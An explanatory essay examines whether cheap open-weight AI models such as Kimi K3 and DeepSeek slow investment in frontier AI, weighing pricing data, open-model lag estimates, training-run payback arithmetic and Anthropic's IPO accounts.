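# Whether cheap open-weight AI models slow investment in frontier AI

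## The claim that cheap open models slow the AI race

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China publish the parameters of their best models, while OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States keep theirs on private servers and sell access. Any company with enough hardware can run a published model, so a good one limits what the closed companies can charge for something similar. Some people have concluded that open-weight models therefore slow the development of more capable AI. Training a leading model costs a great deal before the model earns anything, and if it must then compete with a nearly free one, investors have less reason to fund the next.

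People with opposite aims make this claim. Some who want AI to advance quickly make it as a criticism of open models, while others see the slowdown as a benefit because they think companies are racing toward dangerous systems faster than anyone can make them safe.

### The dispute of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish those parameters, also called weights, on the 27th. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that it was clearly the strongest open model yet. It ranked third on a composite index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lambert put the remaining gap at perhaps three to five months; people had previously been debating figures of six to nine. Within three days Moonshot stopped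 taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

The day after the announcement, Dean Ball posted six observations about K3 on X. Ball had helped draft the Trump administration's AI action plan and had recently joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures. He thought K3 was a very good model, about as good at coding as the best public models of early 2026. But he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and was surprised that "accelerationists", people who want AI to develop as fast as possible, were so excited about them. He explained briefly that such models "deter further AI capex" (capital expenditure, the money companies put into data centres and chips) (reposted in full by onusoz, 2026).

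Ball narrowed the claim when people pressed him on it, according to Chizhik (2026) in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*. He distinguished how fast AI reaches users from how fast the best models improve. He thought open models speed up adoption about as much as closed ones do, but seriously slow improvement in the best models, because a company that spends billions on a lead and then watches a free model match it has little reason to spend billions again. Neil Chilson, formerly of the US Federal Trade Commission, objected that putting AI to work on real problems is also a kind of acceleration. That is a fair objection to the word "decelerationist", but it doesn't address Ball's claim about the best models.

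Joshua Achiam, then also at OpenAI, restated Ball's point as a question about returns on investment and told people who want a slowdown to consider cheap open models as a strategy. Achiam, formerly the company's chief futurist, has since left (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). Ball had meant the point as a criticism, but for people who want a slowdown for safety reasons, the lost investment counts in favour of open models. Lambert, writing from the side of open-model developers, similarly said that Ball "is right" about the economics and that the slowdown would be a net good for society because it would leave more time to work out the hard problems that new capabilities bring.

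Ball works for OpenAI, which sells closed models, and critics raised this conflict of interest. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, compared him to a taco corporation warning about the geopolitical risks of a new taco brand. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competition. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs to ...* also pointed to OpenAI's self-interest. That interest is real but mixed. The idea that Chinese models choke off investment helps a company that wants Washington to restrict them, but a company preparing to sell shares to the public does not obviously gain when a senior employee suggests that free models reduce its returns.

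Most of the anger was about a different part of the post, where Ball wrote that the administration's best strategy would be to create regulatory risk around Chinese open-weight models so that banks and other regulated firms would avoid them. According to News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026), he later said that this was a prediction, not a recommendation, and that he supports open source until AI becomes too dangerous. The original wording partly supports him, since it begins "I would guess". OpenAI later signed an open letter in support of open-weight models. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) dismissed this as a gesture that required no sacrifice from the company. Neither Ball's clarification nor the letter withdrew the economic claim.

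### Earlier versions of the idea

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had used much the same reasoning in October 2022, when he wrote to the company's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models, and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came to light in the *Musk v. Altman* lawsuit, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reprinted it three days after Ball's post. Altman had in mind newcomers who would have to raise money while competing with a free product, whereas Ball was worried about the leading companies. Still, the email is decent evidence that someone who raises money for a lab believed a free model could make funding harder to get, at least for weaker rivals.

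Writers concerned with AI safety arrived at the idea separately. In *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jessicata (2024) used a small formal model to argue that open models, if anything, reduce that incentive. An undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *[Idea to reduce investment in large training runs]*, proposed causing the effect deliberately. Its author reasoned that OpenAI was losing money every year and needed investors, who would fund it only if it could charge more than its computing cost. It could do that if its models were uniquely good, or if customers had already built their software around its interface and did not want to rewrite it. The post proposed weakening the second advantage with free software that lets developers swap one company's model for another's, so that the labs compete on price. A good open-weight model weakens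 the first advantage. The author admitted that the plan might speed up commercial adoption a little, which is an earlier form of Chilson's point.

DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025, briefly unsettled the stock market. Sceptics at the time mostly feared a surplus of computing power, reasoning that if a small Chinese company could train a strong model cheaply, perhaps nobody needed so many chips. That worry is easily confused with Ball's argument, which applies even if the next frontier model costs as much as everyone expects, so long as whoever pays for it cannot keep the revenue.

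R1 also prompted other companies to release open models. At the end of March 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would release its first open model since GPT-2 in 2019, which Fortune (2025) called a big about-face. News Anyway reports that R1 pushed Moonshot's Kimi app from third to seventh place in China by monthly users. Moonshot then turned sharply toward open releases, beginning with Kimi K2 in July 2025, and K3 is partly a result of R1's effect on the company.

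### What a model costs and what it earns

A language model is a very large collection of numbers. In training, an algorithm adjusts those numbers over vast amounts of text until the model can predict and generate language. This computation is called a training run, and the developer pays for it before the model has any customers. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and it costs money every time. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models.

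When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can run the model without paying to train it, but they still pay for inference. Open weights alone don't make a model fully open source, which would require enough code and information about the training for outsiders to study and modify the system. The licence can also restrict how the model is used. Moonshot released K3's weights, a 1.56-terabyte download, on 27 July as promised. According to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a business that sells access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. He found seven companies already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Open weights push prices toward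 the cost of inference when many hosts compete to run the same model, but a licence that gives the developer leverage over the larger hosts may weaken this effect.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, before the company has paid for research and training. Suppose a lab spends $2 billion to train a model, sells $4 billion of access to it in a year, and spends $1.6 billion of that on inference. The gross profit is $2.4 billion, a margin of 60%, and the model pays back its training cost in ten months. Suppose an open rival then forces the lab to halve its price, and usage stays the same. Revenue falls to $2 billion but inference still costs $1.6 billion, so gross profit drops by five sixths to $0.4 billion and the margin to 20%. Payback now takes five years, by which time the model is long obsolete. Lower prices would normally bring in more usage, but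 usage in this example would have to grow sixfold to make up the lost profit.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, which in AI mostly means data centres and chips. It is a looser measure of the race than Ball's post suggests, because companies use the same chips for training and inference. Cheap models might increase AI use so much that companies build more data centres, even while the budget for frontier training shrinks. The Decoder expects at least the growth in use and data centres, citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient use of a resource can raise total demand for it. Capex could therefore rise even if cheap models do slow the race. It could also fall because of a glut of inference capacity, with no effect on the next training run.

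### The argument in five premises

Put as a chain, the argument runs:

1. Open models are close enough substitutes for closed ones to hold prices down.
2. At those prices, labs cannot recover the cost of frontier training runs.
3. Funders respond by paying for less.
4. Less money means slower growth in capability.
5. Slower growth at the frontier makes the race safer.

Ball's complaint depends only on the first four premises, while the fifth turns it into a safety strategy. Each premise can hold to a greater or lesser degree, so the effect can shrink at every step. If open models halved a lab's expected profit but its funders cut the training budget by only a tenth, premise 4 would apply only to that one-tenth cut.

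The first premise is less obvious than the word "free" suggests, because a low price per token saves little if the model uses many more tokens. Ball himself found K3 "very token hungry". Artificial Analysis put the average cost of a task at $0.94 for K3, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. K3 was therefore about half the price of Opus 4.8 but only about 10% cheaper than Sol. On the other hand, much corporate work does not need the best model. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), one investor predicted that open models would eventually handle 95% of business queries and that the remaining 5% might go to OpenAI or Anthropic. The closed labs could still do well if customers valued the hardest 5% highly enough, so the first premise could hold for nearly all use of AI while the second fails.

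Kristian Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, thinks Ball's argument contradicts itself. If customers keep paying for frontier capabilities, he writes, free substitutes pose little threat, and if they switch, they have decided that the premium was not worth paying. In his view, Ball cannot say both that the frontier is valuable and that open weights will eliminate the investment needed to reach it. I think this leaves out time. A new model can be very valuable to its users for four months before an open model matches it. If the lab needed ten months of sales to cover the training run, it has lost money even though everyone agrees the model was valuable. Premise 2 therefore depends on how long the lead lasts compared with how long the model takes to pay for itself.

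Stout also argues that commoditization, in which buyers come to see rival products as interchangeable, need not deter investment. Linux, the free operating system, copied many features of Windows and macOS and became the foundation of Android and much of cloud computing, and the profits moved to other parts of the business. This bears on premise 3 because whoever collects those profits might fund frontier models. Lambert instead sees two ways funding could shrink. Labs would have less profit to reinvest, and investors would value the companies less and so give them less at the next funding round. The second effect could matter more for a lab that depends on outside money, and it can begin before the lab loses any revenue, because investors only have to expect the loss. Lambert accepts both effects and still expects OpenAI and Anthropic to remain among the most valuable companies in the world,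 so he predicts a slower race between the same leaders.

His article also raises a problem for premise 5. Lambert regards a closed frontier a few months ahead of the open one as a buffer that gives people time to learn what a new capability does before everyone has it. When that lead is shorter, open models cut further into the labs' revenue, but people also have less time to prepare. Anyone who adopts cheap open models to slow the race is therefore accepting faster spread of existing frontier capabilities in exchange for slower progress at the frontier.

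The main reply to the whole argument is that the hope of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people), corporate strategy and national rivalry drive frontier spending more than profits from selling models do. If so, premise 3 would fail even if premises 1 and 2 were true, because the people paying for frontier training were never counting on those profits.

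## How far open models push down prices

Premise 1 is, in effect, that open models commoditize closed ones. Once buyers treat rival products as interchangeable, a seller who charges more than the others loses its customers, so margins shrink and prices fall toward the cost of supply, which for a language model is the cost of inference. Evidence of this would be prices close to inference cost and customers who leave when a competitor offers an equivalent model for less.

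### What a closed lab can still charge

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied how hosts compete on the marketplace OpenRouter, using daily data from May to September 2025. Sixteen companies served DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft served GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was sold through five channels at the same price. Weighted by use, the average price that summer was $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

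A closed model has no rival host, so its price depends on what customers would lose by leaving. For a single task, the most its owner can charge is roughly the price of the open alternative, plus the extra value of the closed model's result, plus the cost of switching. Suppose an open model reviews a contract for $0.10, the closed model's review saves $0.40 more of a lawyer's time, and switching would cost the equivalent of $0.05 per contract. The closed lab can charge up to $0.55. If hosts halve the open price, that ceiling drops to $0.50, but if a new open model matches the closed model's quality at the original $0.10, it drops to $0.15. Improving an open model's quality can therefore lower the closed lab's price far more than cutting the open model's price.

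Nagle and Yue think open models probably restrain the prices of closed ones, but their data mostly show competition between hosts. Prices within each model family hardly changed during the study, so the closed labs kept theirs steady even though open alternatives cost 87% less.

Prices fell more in 2026. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* counted three cheap releases in eight days of July: Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, Kimi K3, and SpaceX's Grok 4.5, which was less than half the price of Claude Opus 4.8. By late August, according to the technology blogger Martin Alderson, OpenAI had cut the price of Luna, the cheapest tier of GPT-5.6, by 80% and taken 20% off its flagship, Sol, for three months. In November, Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5.2 at 20% less than the previous version, Inc. Russia reported. Big Technology described only K3 of the three July releases as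 heading for open release, so competition among closed labs probably explains some of these cuts. Still, OpenAI made its largest cut on the tier for easy work, where an open model's answer is most likely to be just as good.

### Other reasons for a low price

Engineers keep finding ways to run models on less hardware. If a lab's costs and prices fall together, it keeps its margin and can fund the next model as easily as before. Alderson thinks OpenAI could afford its price cuts because of efficiency gains and spare capacity, while Anthropic was too short of computing power to do the same. A lab that can't serve all its existing customers has little reason to cut prices, whatever its open rivals charge. Scarce hardware also limits how far anyone can lower prices. Alderson cites the investor Gavin Baker, who expects owners of chips rented out at about $2 an hour to ask for $4 when the contracts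 end. Hosts of open models would have to pay the higher rate too.

Some sellers charge less than cost to win customers, or give discounts in exchange for data. Meta offered Muse Spark 1.2 for $0.10 per million input tokens, against a standard price of $1.25, to customers who let it train on their data. DeepSeek's low prices look more durable. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) relays a report that DeepSeek earned a gross margin of 82.9% on the access it sold to developers in the first seven months of 2026. After other costs, the company lost 715 million yuan on revenue of 475 million. If the figures are right, DeepSeek's revenue from those developers is several times the cost of serving them, so rivals can't count on its prices rising once a subsidy runs out.

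Models with free weights can also be expensive to run. According to The Decoder, K3 doesn't fit on a standard Nvidia DGX B200 server, even in compressed form. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* that it scored third in one word-puzzle test but cost more to run than Claude Fable. He agreed with the commentator David Manheim that computing costs largely dictate what anyone can charge, and he thought Moonshot was charging too little for K3. If so, competition between hosts could push K3's price down to cost and still leave it not far below a closed model's.

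### How far behind open models are

The open-model lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open model that matches it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated this lag using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

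"Not significantly better" is a test that is lenient toward open models. Epoch recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher at least 5% of the time. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. An earlier Epoch analysis found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so there is no sign that the lag is shrinking.

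*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) did find that the lag was shrinking. Open models took about eight and a half months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2, which began the current period of agents carrying out long tasks with tools. This is compatible with Epoch's finding, because the paper timed how long open developers took to match the models that opened each period, whereas Epoch averaged the lag over every day, including the days just after a closed lab had jumped ahead again.

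Nathan Lambert estimates that K3 is three to five months behind the frontier. Mowshowitz put the lag at at least four months and most likely six. He attributes a higher estimate of about eight months to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, but that figure is for the quality of K3's initial training, where Mowshowitz also thinks Moonshot is furthest behind. The lag generally looks longer on tasks that developers can't easily prepare for. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though poor hosting may have lowered the open models' private scores. Clark reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute found open models four to seven months behind on narrow hacking tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and further behind on complete attacks.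 In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities.

The longer estimates of the lag between open and closed models probably matter more for pricing, because customers pay a premium mainly for long, difficult work. By Cloutier and colleagues' count, OpenAI and Anthropic together have recently released a model every 51 days on average. At that rate, a four-month lag covers more than two releases, so by the time an open model matches a closed one, the closed labs are usually selling something better.

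### Why price comparisons disagree

Claude Fable, a closed model, costs roughly 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's open V4, according to Semafor. But the open model K3 was only about 10% cheaper per task than the closed GPT-5.6 Sol. These comparisons suggest very different amounts of pressure on prices.

Part of the difference comes from the models. V4 is a cheap model that does less than Fable, Anthropic's most expensive, while K3 is a large, costly model meant to compete near the top. Token use explains some of the rest. Alderson says the closed flagships cost about five to ten times as much per token as the best open models, but adds that open models tend to use quite a lot more tokens per task. Cost per task accounts for this, though it can change quickly. If OpenAI's temporary 20% discount applied evenly, Sol's cost per task would drop from $1.04 to about $0.83, below K3's $0.94.

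The price of a fixed level of capability falls fastest, because a buyer who doesn't need anything better can keep moving to cheaper models. Nagle and Yue found that, in summer 2025, Alibaba's open Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of graduate-level science and programming, at $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00. A customer satisfied with GPT-4.1 could have cut the price by about nine tenths by switching. The price of the best model available doesn't have to fall. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, about twice the price of Sol.

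The average price that customers pay can also fall without any seller changing its prices. Suppose a closed model costs $10 per million tokens and an open one costs $1. If customers increase the open model's share of their tokens from 20% to 70%, the average price falls from $8.20 to $3.70. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% after March 2026 as Chinese open models grew to more than half of usage. That is good evidence that buyers switched, but it doesn't show that any closed lab lowered its prices.

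### What buyers do

The most detailed usage data come from marketplaces that sell access to many models. Marchandon's *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills* describes a study by the consultancy Capgemini that extends Nagle and Yue's OpenRouter figures into 2026. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) and Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* give figures for a similar service run by the software company Vercel.

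| Marketplace and period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% | Nagle and Yue |
| OpenRouter, September 2026 | 72% | 27% | Marchandon |
| Vercel, end of 2025 | 7% | – | Banyan Hill |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | – | Kitson |
| Vercel, September 2026 | over 71% | about 23% | Banyan Hill |

Open models took most of the volume on both marketplaces within about a year. But Capgemini found open tokens 87% cheaper than closed ones, the same discount Nagle and Yue found in 2025. If open models were pushing closed prices down toward their own, the discount should have narrowed. One likely reason it didn't is that customers moved their easy work to open models and kept using expensive closed ones for the rest.

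Companies do this deliberately, with software called a router that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it. Suppose a company has 100 tasks, and a closed model costs $1 per task while an open one costs $0.10. Sending 80 tasks to the open model and the rest to the closed one cuts the bill from $100 to $28. If the open model fails on eight tasks and the company repeats them on the closed model, the bill rises to $36. The closed lab then handles 28 tasks and collects $28 of the $36, or 78%, close to the actual split on OpenRouter. Chenyu Zhao, a co-founder of the hosting company Fireworks AI, recommends a version of this in which strong models plan the work and cheap ones do most of it. He warns that errors and repeated requests can erase the savings, Inc. Russia reports.

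AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day and runs roughly 40% of its AI work on open models, a share it aims to raise to 70% within a year, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese outlet 机器之心 in *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). The dating company Tinder began sending some of its users' requests to open models after its projected annual AI bill grew from $1 million to $10 million in six months. Thomson Reuters moved document review from Claude to a model it had built on Alibaba's Qwen, Nolan reports. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, built a model on K3 that it says beats Fable 5 and Sol on complex legal tasks. If Harvey is right, companies can move even some difficult work to open models once they have trained one for their own field.

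These companies and marketplaces are not typical. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, and that service handled just under 1% of the market in 2025. Ramp, which tracks business spending, found that only 6.1% of companies buying AI in July 2026 paid a service that hosts open models, up from 4.5% in January. Its economist, Ara Kharazian, had not yet seen open models reduce spending on OpenAI or Anthropic. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) reports that an executive at the consultancy PwC likewise didn't yet see clients using open models at scale. But Ramp counted companies, not how much each one used the models. By August, Fireworks alone was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice what OpenAI's developer service had handled at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Heavy use of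 open models is probably concentrated in a fairly small number of firms.

For each week of summer 2025, Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that an open model beat on both price and benchmark score, then estimated how much customers would have saved by switching. The savings came to between 57% and 80% of all spending on OpenRouter, depending on the benchmark and on how they chose the replacement. Their preferred estimate, scaled up to the whole market, was $24.8 billion a year. They also estimated that open models got 63% to 88% less use than closed models with similar prices and scores, though they don't claim that openness caused this.

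Some of that $24.8 billion surely isn't waste. Benchmarks leave out things customers care about, and the public ones probably overstate how good open models are. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their own tests, yet they still use Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it. Technology chiefs surveyed by the venture capital firm a16z preferred closed models because they improve faster, because their companies had few AI specialists, and because they worried about data security (The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*). Nagle and Yue could not separate such reasons from habit or the cost of switching. Which of these keeps customers makes little difference to a closed lab in the short run, but it matters over a longer period because habits can change quickly once bills rise, and the figures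 for 2026 suggest that some already have.

Another calculation in the same paper weakens the case that open models were what held prices down. Nagle and Yue estimated that if open models vanished and their users moved to the cheapest closed equivalents, those users would pay only $350 million to $1.23 billion a year in total. The figure is low partly because closed labs also sell small, cheap models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite. But the estimate assumes that closed labs would keep their prices the same without open rivals, which is the point in dispute.

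Closed labs also compete with their own cheaper models. In Ramp's data, Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent there. Kharazian concluded that Fable had reached the limit of what businesses would pay, since they wouldn't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one was good enough. But the other 94% of those tokens came from Anthropic's cheaper models, so the company kept the customers and lost only the extra it would have charged them for Fable.

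### What has become a commodity

Many hosts sell access to the same open model at low prices, and customers readily switch models. The investor Tunguz shows that DeepSeek lost its early lead on OpenRouter to MiniMax and Kimi models in late 2025 and early 2026. K3 is a partial exception to the low prices because its licence lets Moonshot seek payment from large hosts. According to Nolan, Moonshot has sought up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from the model, which would keep K3's price above the cost of running it.

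Routine work, such as sorting documents, extracting information and answering customers, is becoming a commodity for buyers with large enough bills. Zhao thinks a new product should often start with an expensive model, to reduce technical risk, and switch to a cheaper one once it has 10,000 to 100,000 users and the monthly bill reaches $10,000 to $100,000. Below that, the savings may not cover the engineer's time to switch.

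AI for long and difficult work has not become a commodity. Half of the executives in Capgemini's survey would keep closed models for tasks complex enough to justify the cost, and few companies can supply those models. Interconnects expects the leading labs to remain an oligopoly, like the large cloud computing companies today. It expects the open-model economy to be larger in total but to spread its profits over many more companies. Big Technology is less sure that the leaders can keep their prices up, because it expects six or more companies to reach the frontier. Competition among closed labs would then erode their margins even if no one released another open model.

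On the marketplaces where open models do best, premise 1 holds for most tokens, but closed labs still collect about three quarters of the money. To keep that revenue, they have to keep releasing new models, because open models match each closed release on most measures within about four to eight months.

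## Whether a lab can still recover the cost of a training run

Each release that keeps closed labs ahead tends to cost more than the last. Premise 2 is that these releases no longer earn back their cost because open rivals hold prices down. This is hard to check because a lab can profit on every request it answers and still lose money on the model, or profit on every model and still lose money as a company.

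### Each model as a business

Profit over a model's life subtracts the cost of developing it, which gross margin leaves out. Company profit subtracts the lab's current spending, much of which goes toward models that have no customers yet.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats each model as a business of its own. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) summarises this view, which Sam Altman shares, as the claim that each model earns enough to cover its own research and development (R&D), but the next model costs more than the surplus. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $2 billion of gross profit the following year, while the lab spends $5 billion on its successor. The company reports a loss of $3 billion. If the successor also earns twice its cost while the lab spends $25 billion on a third model, the loss grows to $15 billion.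 Both models were good investments, and the losses grew only because the lab spent more on each new model.

If Amodei is right, a lab's annual loss is poor evidence for premise 2. The premise would hold if an open rival cut the first model's earnings from $2 billion to, say, $0.8 billion. The lab would then lose money on the model itself, and building bigger models on the same terms would increase its losses.

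A lab may never make much profit even if each of its models earns back its cost. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, argue that a lab can't cut its spending and keep the profit, because its rivals catch up as soon as it slows down. They compare the labs to EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, put all the revenue back into staying ahead, and needed rescuing by 1980. They also cite an Epoch AI estimate that frontier training runs have become about 2.4 times as expensive every year since 2016. At that rate, a lab that releases one model a year must earn 2.4 times each model's cost to pay for the next one from its own sales. A model that earned 1.5 times its cost would be a good investment, but the lab would still need outside money for more than a third of the next model's cost.

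### How long payback takes

Payback time is how long a lab must sell a model before the gross profit covers the cost of developing it. In June 2026, three weeks before Kimi K3, Dean Ball wrote in an essay that Willison (2026) quoted that labs recoup a significant fraction of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competition emerges and margins shrink. He was complaining that US government restrictions on new models were using up some of those months. An open model that catches up sooner also shortens this period, by bringing competition earlier.

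Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $1.5 billion of gross profit a month until an open model matches it, then $0.3 billion a month. If the open model takes eight months to catch up, the lab recovers the cost in 6.7 months. If it takes four, the lab has earned $6 billion by then and needs another 13.3 months to earn the remaining $4 billion, so it recovers the cost in 17.3 months. The lab will probably have replaced the model before that. The last column of the table assumes it does so after a year.

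| Open-model lag | Payback time | Profit or loss on the model after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6.7 months | +$3.2 billion |
| 6 months | 9.3 months | +$0.8 billion |
| 5 months | 13.3 months | −$0.4 billion |
| 4 months | 17.3 months | −$1.6 billion |

Cutting the lag from eight months to seven does not change the payback time, because the lab has recovered its costs by then. Below 6.7 months, each month cut from the lag adds four months to the payback time. Estimates of the actual lag mostly fall between four and eight months, so if real models had costs and earnings like these, whether premise 2 is true would depend on a difference of a month or two in the lag.

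A shorter lag also increases the lab's need for outside money. If the successor costs 2.4 times as much as the first model, or $24 billion, the first model's earnings fall $10.8 billion short of that cost with an eight-month lag and $15.6 billion short with a four-month lag.

The example exaggerates how quickly profits would fall, since customers leave gradually and profits would not drop by four fifths overnight. It also assumes that only an open model can end the period of high profits. A closed rival may end it sooner, or the lab may replace the model with a newer one of its own. If that happens in month four, an open model that arrives in month six takes little further profit from the product, although it can still limit what the lab charges for its older and cheaper models.

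### Whether GPT-5 paid for itself

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and superseded it with GPT-5.2 in December. Sevilla and his co-authors at Epoch AI tried to estimate whether GPT-5 had recovered its costs by then. They had no financial figures for the model alone, so they counted everything OpenAI sold in those four months, including older models and ChatGPT subscriptions.

They put revenue at about $6 billion and inference costs at about $4 billion. That leaves a gross profit of $2 billion, a margin of around 30%, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 45%. Staff cost another $1 billion, sales and marketing $0.5 billion, and offices, lawyers and administration $0.2 billion. The operating margin before any R&D was therefore close to zero, with a central estimate of −5% and an interval of −30% to 10%. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, which probably resulted in a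 loss.

The cost of developing GPT-5 is harder to estimate, because a lab's research can't be cleanly divided among its models. Sevilla and colleagues counted only what OpenAI spent on R&D between releasing its previous reasoning model, o3, in April and releasing GPT-5 in August, which was about $5 billion. GPT-5's gross profit of $0.5 billion a month over four months covered some 40% of that. At the same rate, it would have needed ten months to recover the full amount.

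Starting the count in April understates the development cost because it leaves out earlier research that GPT-5 relied on. But the $5 billion also overstates it, because it covers all of OpenAI's R&D for those months, including work that later models will use. The inference bill includes free ChatGPT users, who took 40% to 50% of the computing. Treating their use as advertising could remove half of the $4 billion inference bill, but gross profit would then be $4 billion, still less than the development cost. At the top of the range for gross margin, gross profit is only $2.7 billion. The conclusion is therefore fairly robust for the four months studied, but less so for the longer period in which GPT-5's research might continue to earn money.

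The estimate is weaker as evidence about open models. Sevilla and colleagues attribute GPT-5's short life to competition from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had arguably surpassed it within three months. GPT-5 therefore shows that a short lead can prevent a lab from recovering its costs, as Ball's argument requires, but the competitor that shortened GPT-5's lead was a closed model.

FutureSearch gives a higher estimate of OpenAI's margins, above 50% through 2025 for all the company's models combined. It attributes the rise to enterprise deals and a shift toward cheaper, older models, but accepts that the margin on frontier models alone fell below 50%. If older models are more profitable to run, a model's earnings may hold up better after it loses its lead than they do in the invented example.

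### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, contains better figures. The company added third-quarter results on 2 November and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

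Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* attributes $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 to convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares, and similar instruments. When Anthropic's valuation rises, these become more valuable to their holders, and accounting rules require the company to record the increase as a loss, even though it pays out no cash. The operating result excludes these charges, so it is a better guide to whether selling AI covers the company's costs.

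| Period | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $0.50 | −$2.14 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $1.82 | −$0.69 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $2.08 | +$0.97 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $1.72 | −$0.57 billion |

Computing costs here include training and research as well as inference. According to Tom's Hardware's calculation in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. That left 85% of its revenue, up from 12% a year earlier.

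Some of the gap between this 85% and GPT-5's 30% comes from accounting. When a customer buys $1 of tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue and OpenAI counts only its share of about 20 cents, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Anthropic then records the cloud company's cut under sales and marketing, where it doesn't reduce gross margin. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 66% after partner fees and marketing. Anthropic also has far fewer free users to pay for, and free access to Claude cost it at most $640 million in the half-year.

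These accounts allow a rough test of Amodei's claim. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss for 2025 add up to total costs of about $12.6 billion. Subtracting a $1.5 billion legal settlement and the $1 billion or so that it spent serving customers in the first half of that year leaves at most $10.1 billion for developing models. In the first six months of 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of revenue left after paying for inference, partner fees and marketing. By this estimate, it earned back its 2025 development spending in six months. The comparison is inexact because some of the 2026 revenue came from models that Anthropic finished that year, which required further spending. Still, the result is much closer to what Amodei described than to what happened with GPT-5.

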